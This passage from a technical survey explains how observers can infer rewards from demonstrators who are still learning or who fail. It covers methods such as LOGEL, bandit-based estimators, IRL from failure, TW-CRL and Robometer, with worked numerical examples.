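| Go in, buy the good bun | 2 | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| Go in, buy the stale bun | 0 | −1.86 | −2.30 |

With both policies, every recovered total is 1.86 too low, which doesn't affect any comparison. The last column shows the estimates of an observer who assumes that the customer has finished learning. This observer underestimates the good bun and thinks a stale bun is worse than going home. The customer went in less often than an expert would have, because they based their judgment of the bakery on a time when they still picked buns at random.

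The theorem requires the learner to use this rule to replace the whole policy in one step. The observer must know both policies, α, the discount factor and the effects of every action. Even then, only the return plus the bonus is guaranteed to improve. For example, someone who always takes the best of three options worth 2, 1 and 0 has a return of 2. A soft improvement with α = 1 would make them choose the options 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, which raises the return plus the bonus from 2 to 2.41 but lowers the average return to 1.58.

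If the learner gets worse for some other reason, the formula still produces a reward under which the change was an improvement. If the bakery customer went back to choosing at random, for example, the observer would infer that the buns are equally good and that both are 0.37 worse than going home. Jacq and colleagues' practical algorithm should reduce the effect of a single relapse, because it fits one reward to a whole series of updates, with a separate shaping term for each.

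In a small grid world where the observer knew the learner's policies exactly, the learner's score rose from −19.7 to 0.72 after one soft improvement. An observer who maximised the recovered reward scored 5.68, the best possible. The method also worked under some violations of its assumptions. When the observer had only recordings and used the wrong α, it scored 4.73, while a learner using soft value iteration, a related rule, scored 3.59. When the learner used Q-learning, which updates its estimates a little after every action, the observer scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99, a difference well within the variation between runs.

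Jacq and colleagues tested observers on simulated robots, scaling the scores so that the learner's first recorded score was 0 and its last was 1. Observers scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. They suspect that Hopper fell over so often early in training that the observer took lying on the ground to be rewarding. The three successes show that the learned rewards were useful, but not how much the observer gained from watching the learner improve, because the initial reward was for imitating the learner's last policy, and the observer started from a copy of that policy and practised further.

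### When an update backfires

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that human learners make mistakes and do not improve constantly. Their method, LOGEL, assumes that the learner adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction in which the expected return rises fastest. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights ω. If ψ(θ) holds the average feature totals of the policy, the update is

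$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_t\,\nabla_\theta\psi(\theta_t)\,\omega,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is now the learning rate. The observer picks the weights that minimise the squared difference between these predicted updates and the actual ones. This is ordinary least squares, and with exact gradients a single update can be enough.

LOGEL requires the learner to adjust its behaviour in the direction that raises the return, but the adjustment can overshoot. Suppose an archer's shots land θ centimetres to the right of the centre, and each has a return of −3θ². The observer knows that the return has the form −ωθ² but not that ω = 3. At θ = 1 the gradient is −6, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the archer shifts their aim by −3 and now misses by 2 centimetres on the left. The return has dropped from −3 to −12. An observer who assumed that later attempts were better would infer that the archer preferred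 larger misses. LOGEL sets the shift equal to the learning rate times the gradient, −3 = 0.5 × (−2ω), and gets the correct weight, ω = 3.

When the learning rates are unknown, LOGEL estimates them along with the weights and requires the rates to be positive. It can then recover only the relative sizes of the weights, because doubling all the weights and halving all the rates gives the same updates. Requiring positive rates keeps a weaker form of the steady-progress assumption, that a small enough step in the same direction would have been an improvement. This allows for overshooting but not for relapsing into an old habit. The method can infer nothing from an expert who has reached the optimum, because the gradient is zero and there are no updates to explain.

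Ramponi and colleagues compared LOGEL with Jacq and colleagues' earlier method on four kinds of learner in a grid world. LOGEL recovered the reward from all four, including those that did not follow the gradient. The earlier method failed with the gradient-based learner and needed more updates with two of the others. LOGEL also recovered a useful reward on Hopper, where the earlier method had failed. But LOGEL only had to learn weights for two hand-picked features there, the robot's change in position and the effort it used, while the earlier method had to learn a neural network from scratch.

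Both methods assume that the learner's objective stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses gradient-following agents whose reward jumps from time to time. Its algorithm uses a constant step size instead of a shrinking one, so its reward estimate can follow the changes.

### More exploration, better estimates

Guo and colleagues study how accurately an observer can infer rewards from the choices of a single demonstrator who is still learning. They use the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. The demonstrator repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a random payoff between 0 and 1 whose average depends on the option. The observer sees the choices but not the payoffs, and knows the best option's average payoff but not which option it is.

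They prove a limit that holds for every method of estimation. If the demonstrator tries option *i* an average of $n_i$ times, then for a broad class of bandits there is a second, similar bandit such that the expected error in the option's estimated average is, on at least one of the two, at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}},\,1\right).$$

Halving this limit takes four times as many tries, because even someone who saw the payoffs would need that many to average out the randomness.

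Some learners reveal far less than the limit allows. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who explores at random for a period fixed in advance and then commits to the option that did best. This person's average regret shrinks towards zero, but their choices reveal only which option did best. The same is largely true of the café visitor, who would have visited each café ten times however bad the coffee was. To reveal how much the options differ, a learner has to explore for longer when the options are harder to tell apart.

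Successive elimination does this. The demonstrator tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average payoff falls more than 2*C* below the best, where

$$C=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}},$$

*T* is the planned number of choices, and *n* is the number of times each remaining option has been tried. When an option is dropped, the observer can infer that it was about 2*C* worse than the best. With *T* = 10,000, an option dropped after 300 tries is about 0.50 worse than the best, and one dropped after 1,200 tries is about 0.25 worse.

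The same idea works for upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learners. They always pick the option with the highest score, which is its average payoff plus a margin that shrinks as they try it more often. When such a learner last switches from an option to the favourite, the two scores are nearly equal, so the observer can estimate the difference in payoffs from the difference in margins. The observer can therefore recover the rewards even though a UCB learner can return to poor options throughout the recording, which means later choices are not reliably better than earlier ones.

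Guo and colleagues prove that the errors of both estimators shrink at the rate given by their limit, apart from a logarithmic factor. With two options, the error is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of the gap to the demonstrator's regret. If the demonstrator picks the worse option four times as many times, the observer's error in estimating the gap is therefore about half as large.

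They also applied the UCB estimator to simulated experiments based on real battery data, in which a program searched for the charging protocol that gives batteries the longest life. With 20 protocols, the estimated lifetimes became more accurate as the search went on. An engineer who knows the search program could therefore learn about the rejected protocols from the order of the experiments alone. An observer who knows the kind of algorithm but not the constant in its margins can recover the gaps only up to a common factor. The proofs also don't cover demonstrators who randomise their choices, as people do.

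### Learners and experts compared

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) compared simulated learners with Boltzmann-rational experts whose policy never changed. In their simplest example, action A usually produces an apple and action B usually produces a banana, but with probability ε the outcomes are swapped. As ε approaches 0.5, the action has less effect on the outcome, so the expert's choices reveal less about which fruit they prefer. At 0.5, the expert chooses at random.

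A learner doesn't know this. After getting an apple from action A, a learner who prefers apples tends to repeat A, and one who prefers bananas tends to switch. The observer can see which fruit appeared, so the second choice is equally informative whatever ε is. At ε = 0.5, the choice is informative only because the learner wrongly believes the action matters.

Giles and Chan also constructed four reward functions that differ only by shaping, so the expert behaves identically under all of them. A learner's behaviour still revealed the true one. The corridor's two equivalent rewards show why. The first gives −1 for every step, while the second gives 1 for each step along the shortest route and −3 for each step the wrong way. Suppose a learner initially expects 0 from every action and happens to take the shortest route first. Under the first reward the total is −8, so fetching the key now looks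 worse than walking right from cell 2, and the learner becomes more likely to try that instead. Under the second the total is 8, so the learner becomes more likely to fetch the key again.

This extra information removes an ambiguity about the reward only if we know or assume what the learner expected at the start. Suppose a learner with the first reward is a pessimist who initially expects the total penalty from every situation to be twice what it would be under the best behaviour. They would find −8 better than expected and would behave exactly like the second learner.

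In a 5-by-5 grid world with 25 possible rewards, learners were more informative about the reward than experts when both chose quite randomly, and less informative when both usually chose the action that looked best. In randomly generated tasks, a learner revealed less per attempt than an expert but more in total. Giles and Chan explain that an expert repeatedly gives very clear evidence on the same question, while a learner gives weaker evidence on many different questions.

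They then gave the observer the wrong model of the demonstrator. It initially assigned the true reward a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, this had risen only slightly, whether the observer mistook a learner for an expert or an expert for a learner. The inferences were worst for the early attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did less harm. Some simulated learners judged an action partly by the actual result of the rest of the attempt and partly by their current estimate of what would follow, with a number λ between 0 and 1 setting the mix. When the true λ was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20%. Only the largest errors in λ were about as harmful as assuming that the demonstrator wasn't learning. However,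 all these demonstrators were simulated, and the observer's model of how they learned always belonged to the right family, which is unlikely with people.

### Helping someone who is still learning

A wrong model does more damage when the observer acts on it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a person suggests an option and a robot decides which option to take. The person sees the payoff, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

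If the person already knows the best option and only occasionally suggests another, the robot can take whichever option the person has suggested most often. On average it makes only a finite number of mistakes, however long the task goes on. Chan and colleagues prove that the same strategy can fail permanently with a greedy learner, who always suggests the option that has done best so far. For example, the person might be choosing between a café that is reliably average and an excellent one that happened to serve a bad first meal. The person keeps suggesting the average café, the robot keeps agreeing, and the person never finds out that the other is better. The robot can avoid this by continuing to try every option, less and less often, so that the person's favourite eventually becomes the best one.

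Researchers trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner choose among four options over 50 rounds. The table shows how much the robot added to the learner's total payoff, compared with leaving the learner alone.

| How the learner chooses | Robot knows the learning rule | Robot assumes an expert who sometimes slips |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 3.75 | −1.97 |
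| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options it is unsure about, with some noise | 2.43 | 1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed the person was an expert, its help was worse than no help in four of the five cases. Chan and colleagues also gave robots a model of the wrong kind of learner. By the figures in their paper, this was better than assuming an expert in 16 of the 20 mismatched pairs, but it was still often worse than no help. The learner that usually picks the best option so far benefited only when the robot had the correct model.

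The learner who stays after a win and switches after a loss performs poorly, since they abandon even the best option after a single bad payoff. But payoffs in this task are either 0 or 1, so the robot can infer the last payoff exactly from the learner's next suggestion and learn as though it had seen the payoff itself. With the robot's help, this learner's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. A demonstrator's usefulness to an observer therefore depends more on how clearly their choices reflect their experience than on how well they perform.

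### What improvement on average can guarantee

Guo and colleagues' approach requires the observer to know the learner's algorithm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from much weaker assumptions. They consider a no-regret learner, whose total regret after *T* choices is at most *f*(*T*), where *f*(*T*)/*T* shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. This limits the average regret rather than the regret of each choice, so the definition includes both the person who forgets the key on attempts 1, 4, 9 and so on, and an expert who never improves because they were perfect from the start.

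To choose well, the observer can copy the learner's last action, predicting a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for everything else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 on its first guess and, on each later guess, exactly what the learner lost one step earlier, so its total loss is at most 1 + *f*(*T*). An observer copying the forgetful learner would forget the key on attempts 2, 5, 10 and so on, but its average loss would still shrink towards zero. For tasks with several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus *f*(*T*).

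No method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the size of the rewards. Suppose a learner with three options always picks the first. This fits both rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and rewards of one third each, and more observations don't show which is right. The safest guess is halfway between the two, which is off by 0.41 (in Euclidean distance) at every step in either case. The total error therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, *T*.

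This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, whose learners keep trying an option until they have evidence against it. Low regret alone doesn't require this, and it acts like the declared bounds in Kim and colleagues' method. If a learner's regret over 100 choices is at most 10, an option they picked 20 times can be at most 0.5 worse than the best. But the record contains no evidence that it is worse at all, and an option they never tried could be worse by any amount.

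Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other learner makes Boltzmann choices based on an estimate of the rewards, and the total error in that estimate grows more slowly than *T*. Here the observer can recover the sizes of the gaps between rewards by counting choices. The observer treats each action's share of the choices as a Boltzmann probability, takes its logarithm and divides by β, the parameter that sets how strongly the learner favours better actions. Suppose the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, β is 1, and the learner makes 100 random choices before discovering the true rewards. After 1,000 choices, the gaps calculated from the expected shares are 0.91 and 0.80 instead of 1 and 1. After 10,000, they are 0.99 and 0.98, because the random choices are only 1% of the total.

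This works because the learner keeps choosing worse options. With these rewards, their average loss stays at 0.42 per choice, so they are not a no-regret learner. The observer also has to know β, since the counts determine only β times each reward gap. The error bound gets worse when some actions are rare. With β = 5, the learner would pick the worst option about once in 22,000 choices, so the observer would need a very long record to estimate that option's reward.

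Some cases remain open:

| What the observer wants | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| To choose well | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| To predict Boltzmann choices under the true reward | Impossible to guarantee | Conjectured |
| To recover the sizes of the rewards | Impossible to guarantee | Guaranteed |

For a task with one state, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method's total error in predicting the Boltzmann choices grows no faster than β√(*kT*), where *k* is the number of actions. They also conjecture a similar bound for tasks with many states, and they prove that an observer who could predict the choices this well could also choose well. In the one-state case, their result on sizes already gives a weaker guarantee of choosing well, once the learner has tried every action. If no estimated reward is off by more than *e*, picking the action with the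 highest estimate loses at most 2*e*. The conjectured bounds would be stronger because they don't get worse when some actions are rare.

### Paying the learner to reveal more

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer could gain by influencing the learner as well as watching. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that an observer can overcome the impossibility result by using payments. If someone always goes to the same café, an observer can't tell whether they prefer it slightly or greatly. But if another café starts paying its customers, a no-regret learner must eventually switch once the payment exceeds the extra value they place on the first café.

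Zhang and colleagues infer a no-regret learner's preferences by repeatedly reducing the payment for whatever the learner currently favours. Over time, the average payments cancel the learner's preferences and so reveal them. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of the desired precision, and no method can improve on that. Gradually raising the payment until the learner switches isn't reliable, because the learner's choices also depend on earlier payments. A learner who has done better than any fixed choice so far can choose arbitrarily for a while and still have low regret.

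When there are several learners, Zhang and colleagues also send each one signals, so that they can study one learner's preferences at a time. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) extends the approach to games with a sequence of moves. Even with payments, the observer learns only how much better one action is than another, because adding the same amount to the value of every action never changes what a learner does.

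## What can be inferred from a demonstration that fails?

Learners fail often, so recordings of practice include many attempts that never reach the goal. A failed attempt shows at least one thing to avoid and may also show most of the right way to do the task. How much an observer can learn from it depends on what they know about the outcome.

Suppose someone forgets the key to a corridor's locked door, walks four steps to the door and leaves. If nobody records that the attempt failed, a program that labels progress by time gives the locked door a score of 4/4 = 1, the same as it would give an open door. The locked door's true value is −0.5, on a scale where the start is 0 and success is 1. An observer who assumes the person acted near-optimally makes a similar error and infers that they wanted to stand at the door.

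Knowing that the attempt failed prevents this error. The simplest way to use that knowledge is to label every frame of the recording zero, which does little harm when the attempt achieved nothing. But someone else might fetch the key and give up in cell 5, one step from the door, where the true value is 0.875. With nine such near successes for every success, a model trained on these labels would score cell 5 with the key at about 0.09, so a robot that stopped one step short would score barely higher than one that never moved. ReTVL labels only the last frame of a failed recording zero, which keeps the useful part but lets the score rise until just before the end.

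### Searching near the failed attempts

*Donut as I do* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) treated a failed demonstration as an example of what not to do. The fuller account, *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012), argues that failures also show roughly what the person thought would work, and that the differences between attempts suggest how widely to search.

In one of their tasks, a robot arm had to flip a foam block so that it stood on end. With too little momentum the block fell back, and with too much it toppled over. The robot learned from two failed human attempts and did not know which of them was better. To choose its speed at each position of the arm, it used a distribution that subtracts a narrow bell curve from a wide one:

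$$D(x)=2\,\mathcal N\!\left(x\mid\mu,\Sigma/r_\alpha^2\right)-\mathcal N\!\left(x\mid\mu,\Sigma/r_\beta^2\right),\qquad r_\alpha<r_\beta .$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance of the speeds in the demonstrations. Where the demonstrations agreed, the distribution stayed close to a bell curve, so the robot copied them. Where they differed, the distribution had a dip in the middle and a peak on either side.

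After one push that was too weak and one that was too strong, a person would probably try something in between. The robot's search could reach that range, but nothing directed it to the midpoint. If one bell curve covers both attempts, the midpoint is the mean, which the method deliberately makes less likely. Grollman and Billard's reason is that averaging only makes sense if the failures are spread evenly around success, which they consider a very strong assumption.

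Across ten pairs of failed demonstrations, the robot needed an average of 4.2 tries to flip the block. In a second task, launching a ball into a basket, it averaged 6.7. These results show that failures alone can guide a search, but both tasks involved moving a single joint.

With more parameters to set, the best guide was often the person's most recent failure. Grollman and Billard recorded six people searching for settings that worked, removed each person's final, successful attempt, and had a program search from the failures. In one of the harder tests, searching around the last failure took fewer tries than searching around the average failure for four of the six people. For one person the number of tries fell from 3,356 to 335, but for another it rose from 13,000 to 64,756. They conclude that people improve over time. However, all six people eventually succeeded, so each person's last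 failure came just before a success. The last attempt of someone who gave up might be a much worse guide.

### Moving away from failures

Those experiments searched for a successful movement without inferring a reward. In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum causal entropy IRL to learn a reward from successes and failures together. Let $\tilde\mu^D$ and $\tilde\mu^F$ be the average feature totals of the successes and the failures. Let $\mu^\pi_D$ and $\mu^\pi_F$ be the learned policy's totals when it starts from the same situations as each group. The method solves

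$$\max_{\pi,\theta,z}\; H(\pi)+\sum_k\theta_k z_k-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu^\pi_D=\tilde\mu^D,\;\; \mu^\pi_F-\tilde\mu^F=z .$$

*H* is the policy's entropy, *z* measures how far the policy's totals are from those of the failures, and λ limits the weights θ on that difference. The policy must therefore match the successes, and it gains from being unlike the failures. The learned reward weights are the sum of two parts, which the algorithm updates in each round:

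$$w^D\leftarrow w^D-\alpha\,(\mu^\pi_D-\tilde\mu^D),\qquad w^F=\frac{\mu^\pi_F-\tilde\mu^F}{\lambda}.$$

The second rule can penalise something that the demonstrators always did right. Suppose a delivery robot is scored on two features, keeping off a flower bed and reaching the right house. The successful demonstrations score 1 on both. The failed ones score 1 for keeping off the flower bed but 0 for reaching the right house. An untrained robot keeps off the flower bed half the time. With λ = 0.5, the failures give keeping off the flower bed a weight of (0.5 − 1)/0.5 = −1, because the robot does it less often than they did and the rule pushes its behaviour further from theirs.

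Shiarlis and colleagues argue that the problem corrects itself for features that both groups share, because matching the successes moves the policy back towards the shared behaviour and the penalty shrinks as the policy approaches it. They are right if the successful demonstrators also had the chance to walk on the flower bed. Suppose the weights start at zero, α is 0.1, and the probability of keeping off the flower bed is the logistic function of the total weight on keeping off. The robot keeps off in only 20% of runs after three rounds, but in more than half after sixteen, and the share keeps growing. Starting with a large λ and reducing it gradually, as Shiarlis and colleagues recommend for stability, makes the initial dip smaller.

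But if the successful runs all started at a gate with no flower bed within reach, the policy matches them on keeping off the flower bed whatever its weights are. The first rule then never changes the weight on this feature, so nothing counteracts the second rule. The total weight settles at about −1.7, and the robot tramples the flower bed in 84% of the runs that start beside it.

The update rules also limit how much the failures can contribute. Once the weights stop changing, the policy's totals equal those of the successes, as in ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL. Failures can therefore affect the final reward only where the successes leave it undetermined, as with the flower bed. Elsewhere, they can only change how quickly the algorithm converges.

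In simulations of a robot that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle, the method learned faster than ordinary IRL and did better from new starting positions. It also helped when the failed demonstrations reached the target, as the successful ones did. The demonstrations covered only five starting positions, so the successful ones left much of the reward undetermined, and failures should help in such cases.

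The simulated failures came from an agent whose objective rewarded hitting the obstacle. For a test based on real data, the researchers recorded 59 failures by deliberately driving a simulated robot into people, making it follow them or stopping it next to them. A person who fails while trying to succeed does many of the same things as a person who succeeds, so features shared by successes and failures are likely to matter more in accidental failures than in these deliberate ones.

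Later methods often use the robot's own failures, which are plentiful. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) applied the same update rules to a learner's failed attempts, and asked a human for new demonstrations only of the parts the learner struggled with. In *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) trained a classifier to measure how much a robot's behaviour differs from past failures, and used the result as a reward.

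### Blaming the end of a failed attempt

Feature totals contain no information about when an attempt went wrong. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, estimate this from time alone. They define a trap state as one from which the goal is unreachable, and assume that every failed attempt starts outside a trap and ends in one. The chance that the robot is already in a trap therefore grows with time. For step *t* of an attempt with a limit of *T* steps, they set this chance to

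$$w(t)=1-(1-p_t)^{t},\qquad p_t=\frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the chance of entering a trap at step *t*. It rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the limit, and with a larger α, most of the rise comes later.

Each state in a successful demonstration has the label +*w*(*t*), and each state in a failed one has −*w*(*t*). A network learns to predict these labels, and its predictions become the reward. This reverses the steady-progress assumption for failures by assuming that they get steadily worse.

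In practice, the labels affect only the last few steps. With the settings that Li and colleagues list for their mazes (α = 2 and *T* = 300), the weight is 0.01 five steps before the end, 0.52 three steps before and over 0.99 after that. If the decisive mistake happens at step 10, its label is practically zero. This works in a maze where the robot gets stuck where it went wrong, because the last state is the trap. But if someone drops the only key down a drain and then goes to sit on a bench, an observer who can't see the key would attribute the failure to the bench.

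A near success breaks the assumption differently, because it doesn't end in a trap. In the corridor with a limit of 8 steps, someone who pauses once at the start and then takes the direct path runs out of time in cell 5 with the key. The table compares this attempt with a success, using α = 2.

| State, key in hand | Label in the success | Label in the near success | Average, one of each | Average, nine near successes per success |
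|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Cell 4 | 0.10 | −0.64 | −0.27 | −0.56 |
| Cell 5 | 0.64 | −1.00 | −0.18 | −0.84 |
| Cell 6, door open | 1.00 | never visited | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one near success and one success, the approach to the door has a negative reward, but the reward for opening the door outweighs it. With nine near successes per success, the reward totals about −1.5 for the approach and 1 for opening the door, so a robot would do better to stay at the start if the task ends when the door opens.

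In Li and colleagues' method, unequal numbers of successes and failures can change the sign of a state's reward, although they say the imbalance merely rescales it. Their formula multiplies the chance that the state is a goal by the number of successes, then subtracts the chance that it is a trap multiplied by the number of failures. A state with chances of 0.6 and 0.2 has a positive reward when the numbers are equal, but a negative one when failures are nine times as common. The method adds the robot's own attempts to the data during training, and most of the early ones may be failures.

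TW-CRL nevertheless did well in Li and colleagues' experiments. It had the highest average return in seven of eight simulated tasks and was practically tied for first in the eighth. In the harder of two mazes with traps, it scored 201, compared with 114 for the next best method. When they replaced the time weights with constant labels of +1 and −1, the robot learned more slowly and did worse in both mazes. These results are good evidence for blaming the end of a failed attempt when the environment has real traps, but no experiment varied when the decisive mistake occurred. They acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to repetitive or back-and-forth movements and that each new task needs its own tuning.

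### Comparing whole attempts

Another approach is to give failed attempts no progress labels. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROBOMETER* that time labels are easy to assign to expert recordings but ill-defined for failures, where progress may go up and down. Their model therefore learns progress labels only from successful demonstrations and from some recordings that come with a score for partial progress. It learns from other failures by comparing whole recordings.

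Robometer builds on a vision-language model with four billion parameters. During training, it receives an instruction and two videos, both eight frames long so that it can't use duration as a clue to quality. One part of the network predicts progress at each frame of the first video, and another predicts whether the task is complete. A third takes both videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. The total loss is the sum of all three errors.

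The pairs come from three sources:

- A successful attempt and a failed one at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores.
- Videos of two different tasks, of which only one matches the instruction. The progress target for the other is zero throughout.
- A stretch of a successful recording, and the same stretch partly or wholly rewound, with falling labels as in ReWiND.

The outcome, the instruction or the playback direction determines which video in each of these pairs is better, so nobody has to judge them by hand. Comparisons also let Liang and colleagues use successful recordings that continue for varying amounts of time after the task is done. Time labels would mislead in those recordings.

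Robometer was trained on RBM-1M, which contains 1,059,370 trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot. Each pairing of a video with an instruction counts as one trajectory, so the same event can be counted several times. About 140,000 trajectories come from collections that include failures or attempts of mixed quality, and almost three-quarters of those trajectories are simulated.

Liang and colleagues tested how much the comparisons helped by training versions of the model with and without them. They evaluated these versions on recordings from scenes that were not in the training data, some made with unfamiliar robots. Kendall's τ measures how well a model's final scores rank failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are in the right order as in the wrong order.

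| Training | VOC on successes | Kendall's τ | Final score, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC barely changed while the ranking score doubled, which is further evidence that agreement with time on successful recordings is little guide to how a model scores failures. More than two-thirds of the improvement in ranking came from comparisons that used only reversed videos and mismatched instructions, with no real failures.

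RoboReward-4B, the best competing model, had a τ of 0.50. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data instead of their own, its τ was 0.55, so most of Robometer's lead came from its larger training set. Further training on a separate set of 11,000 robot failures, corrections and successes raised Robometer's τ from 0.44 to 0.80, while the vision-language model it was built on reached only 0.10 with the same training.

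Robometer's better rankings led to higher success rates on robots. A robot arm that started with a success rate of 20% reached 85% after at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, compared with 55% using RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

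Liang and colleagues also trained robots on a fixed mixture of expert and poor demonstrations. Success rates with Robometer's rewards averaged 2.4 times those with the best alternative. Each of these results comes from 20 trials, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the advantage appeared in several quite different uses.

### What a comparison leaves open

A comparison shows that one attempt was worse than another, but not where it went wrong. Suppose the demonstrator whose key falls through a grating in cell 4 and slides back to cell 0 doesn't notice this time, walks on to the locked door and gives up. The true value, rescaled, rises to 0.75, drops to −0.25 when the key falls, and ends at −0.5. A score that stays at zero throughout, or one that rises steadily to 0.9, would fit the comparison equally well, because either would also place this attempt below a success.

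A ranking constrains the scores of a failed attempt less in Robometer than in T-REX. T-REX compares the sums of the rewards it assigns, so a ranking constrains the failed attempt's total. In Robometer, a separate part of the network makes the comparison, and the loss does not link its output to the progress scores. If a failed attempt in a ranked pair has no progress label, its frame-by-frame scores can take any values without changing the loss for that pair. The table shows that comparisons still improve these scores, but this must happen indirectly, through the parts of the network that both predictions share.

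The comparison may not even require the whole attempt. A last frame that shows a marker on the table instead of in its holder is often enough to identify the failure. This may help explain why Robometer separates successes from failures well but barely detects the mistakes that precede a retry, since a recording with a successful retry ends like any other success. Reversed videos have the same limits here as in ReWiND.

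Near successes also remain a problem, because Robometer compares two attempts only if one succeeded and the other failed, or if their progress scores differ. It therefore never learns from comparing two unscored failures at the same task. An attempt that ends one step from the goal and one that never begins both count only as worse than a success. If someone scored or ranked the failures, the model could learn that the first was better, but it would still have to infer which part of the attempt made it better.

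## Can the demonstrator's errors be modelled directly?

An observer can drop the steady-progress assumption by modelling what the demonstrator believes, how they plan and how they make mistakes. Such a model can often recover the objective even from a demonstration full of mistakes. But the observer has to decide in advance which errors are possible, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal that. In the worst case, a small flaw in the model leads to a large error in the inferred objective.

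### False beliefs

The person who walks to the corridor's locked door without the key may have thought it was unlocked. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models people who choose actions by what those actions would cost in the world as they believe it to be:

$$P(a\mid b,g)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\hat Q_g(b,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\hat Q_g(b,a')\big)}.$$

Here $\hat Q_g(b,a)$ is the estimated cost of reaching goal *g* if the person takes action *a* while believing they are in situation *b*. A larger β makes lower-cost actions more likely. The observer infers the goal and the belief together from how well each combination predicts the recorded actions.

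With β = 1, someone who knows that the door is locked would take the four steps towards it through random slips with a probability of only about 0.0002. For someone who thinks it is unlocked, each of those steps leads to a total reward 2 higher than a step the other way, and the probability of taking all four is 0.60. The walk is therefore *e*<sup>8</sup> times as probable under the false belief as under random slips, the same factor as for a one-off bonus of 10 for visiting the door.

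The choice between the false belief and the bonus, which represents a liking for the door, depends only on the observer's prior. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 89% for an informed person who slips at random, 10% for a false belief and 1% for a liking for the door. After the recording, these become 0.3%, 91% and 9%. Random slips are now very unlikely, but the false belief is still ten times as likely as the liking.

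A second attempt can distinguish the two explanations, as long as the person remembers the first attempt. If they now go straight to the key, the two steps there have a probability of 0.78 for someone who has learned that the door is locked, and 0.06 for someone who could earn the bonus again. The odds in favour of the false belief rise from 10:1 to about 130:1.

### Plans that people abandon

People also make plans and then drop them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer preferences together with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. Unlike ordinary discounting, hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as a reward gets closer.

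Suppose a doughnut is worth 10, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 18, the café is three steps beyond the doughnut shop, and *k* = 1. Ten steps before the shop, the doughnut has a discounted value of 10/11 = 0.91 and the meal 18/14 = 1.29, so the person sets out for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut's value is 10 and the meal's is 18/4 = 4.5, so the person stops for the doughnut. An observer who assumed steady progress would conclude that the doughnut had been the goal all along.

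This person is naive, meaning they don't foresee the change of mind. A sophisticated planner foresees it and takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues' model includes both types and calculates which combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting fit the observed route.

In one test, someone went to the doughnut shop twice and took the longer route to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, whereas a model without inconsistent discounting inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The paper calls this a majority, but the margin of error includes an even split.

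Two other experiments show how much people's explanations depend on background knowledge. When participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen the walker choose the café twice, they gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. Without that background, and with a closed noodle shop on the longer route, participants more often gave false beliefs or simple preferences as explanations. Some suggested, for example, that the walker had wanted noodles and settled for the café. Similarly, in Evans and colleagues' model, the more confident the walker was that the noodle shop was open, the more they must have wanted noodles to take that route. If they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of how much they like noodles.

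### Planning a few steps at a time
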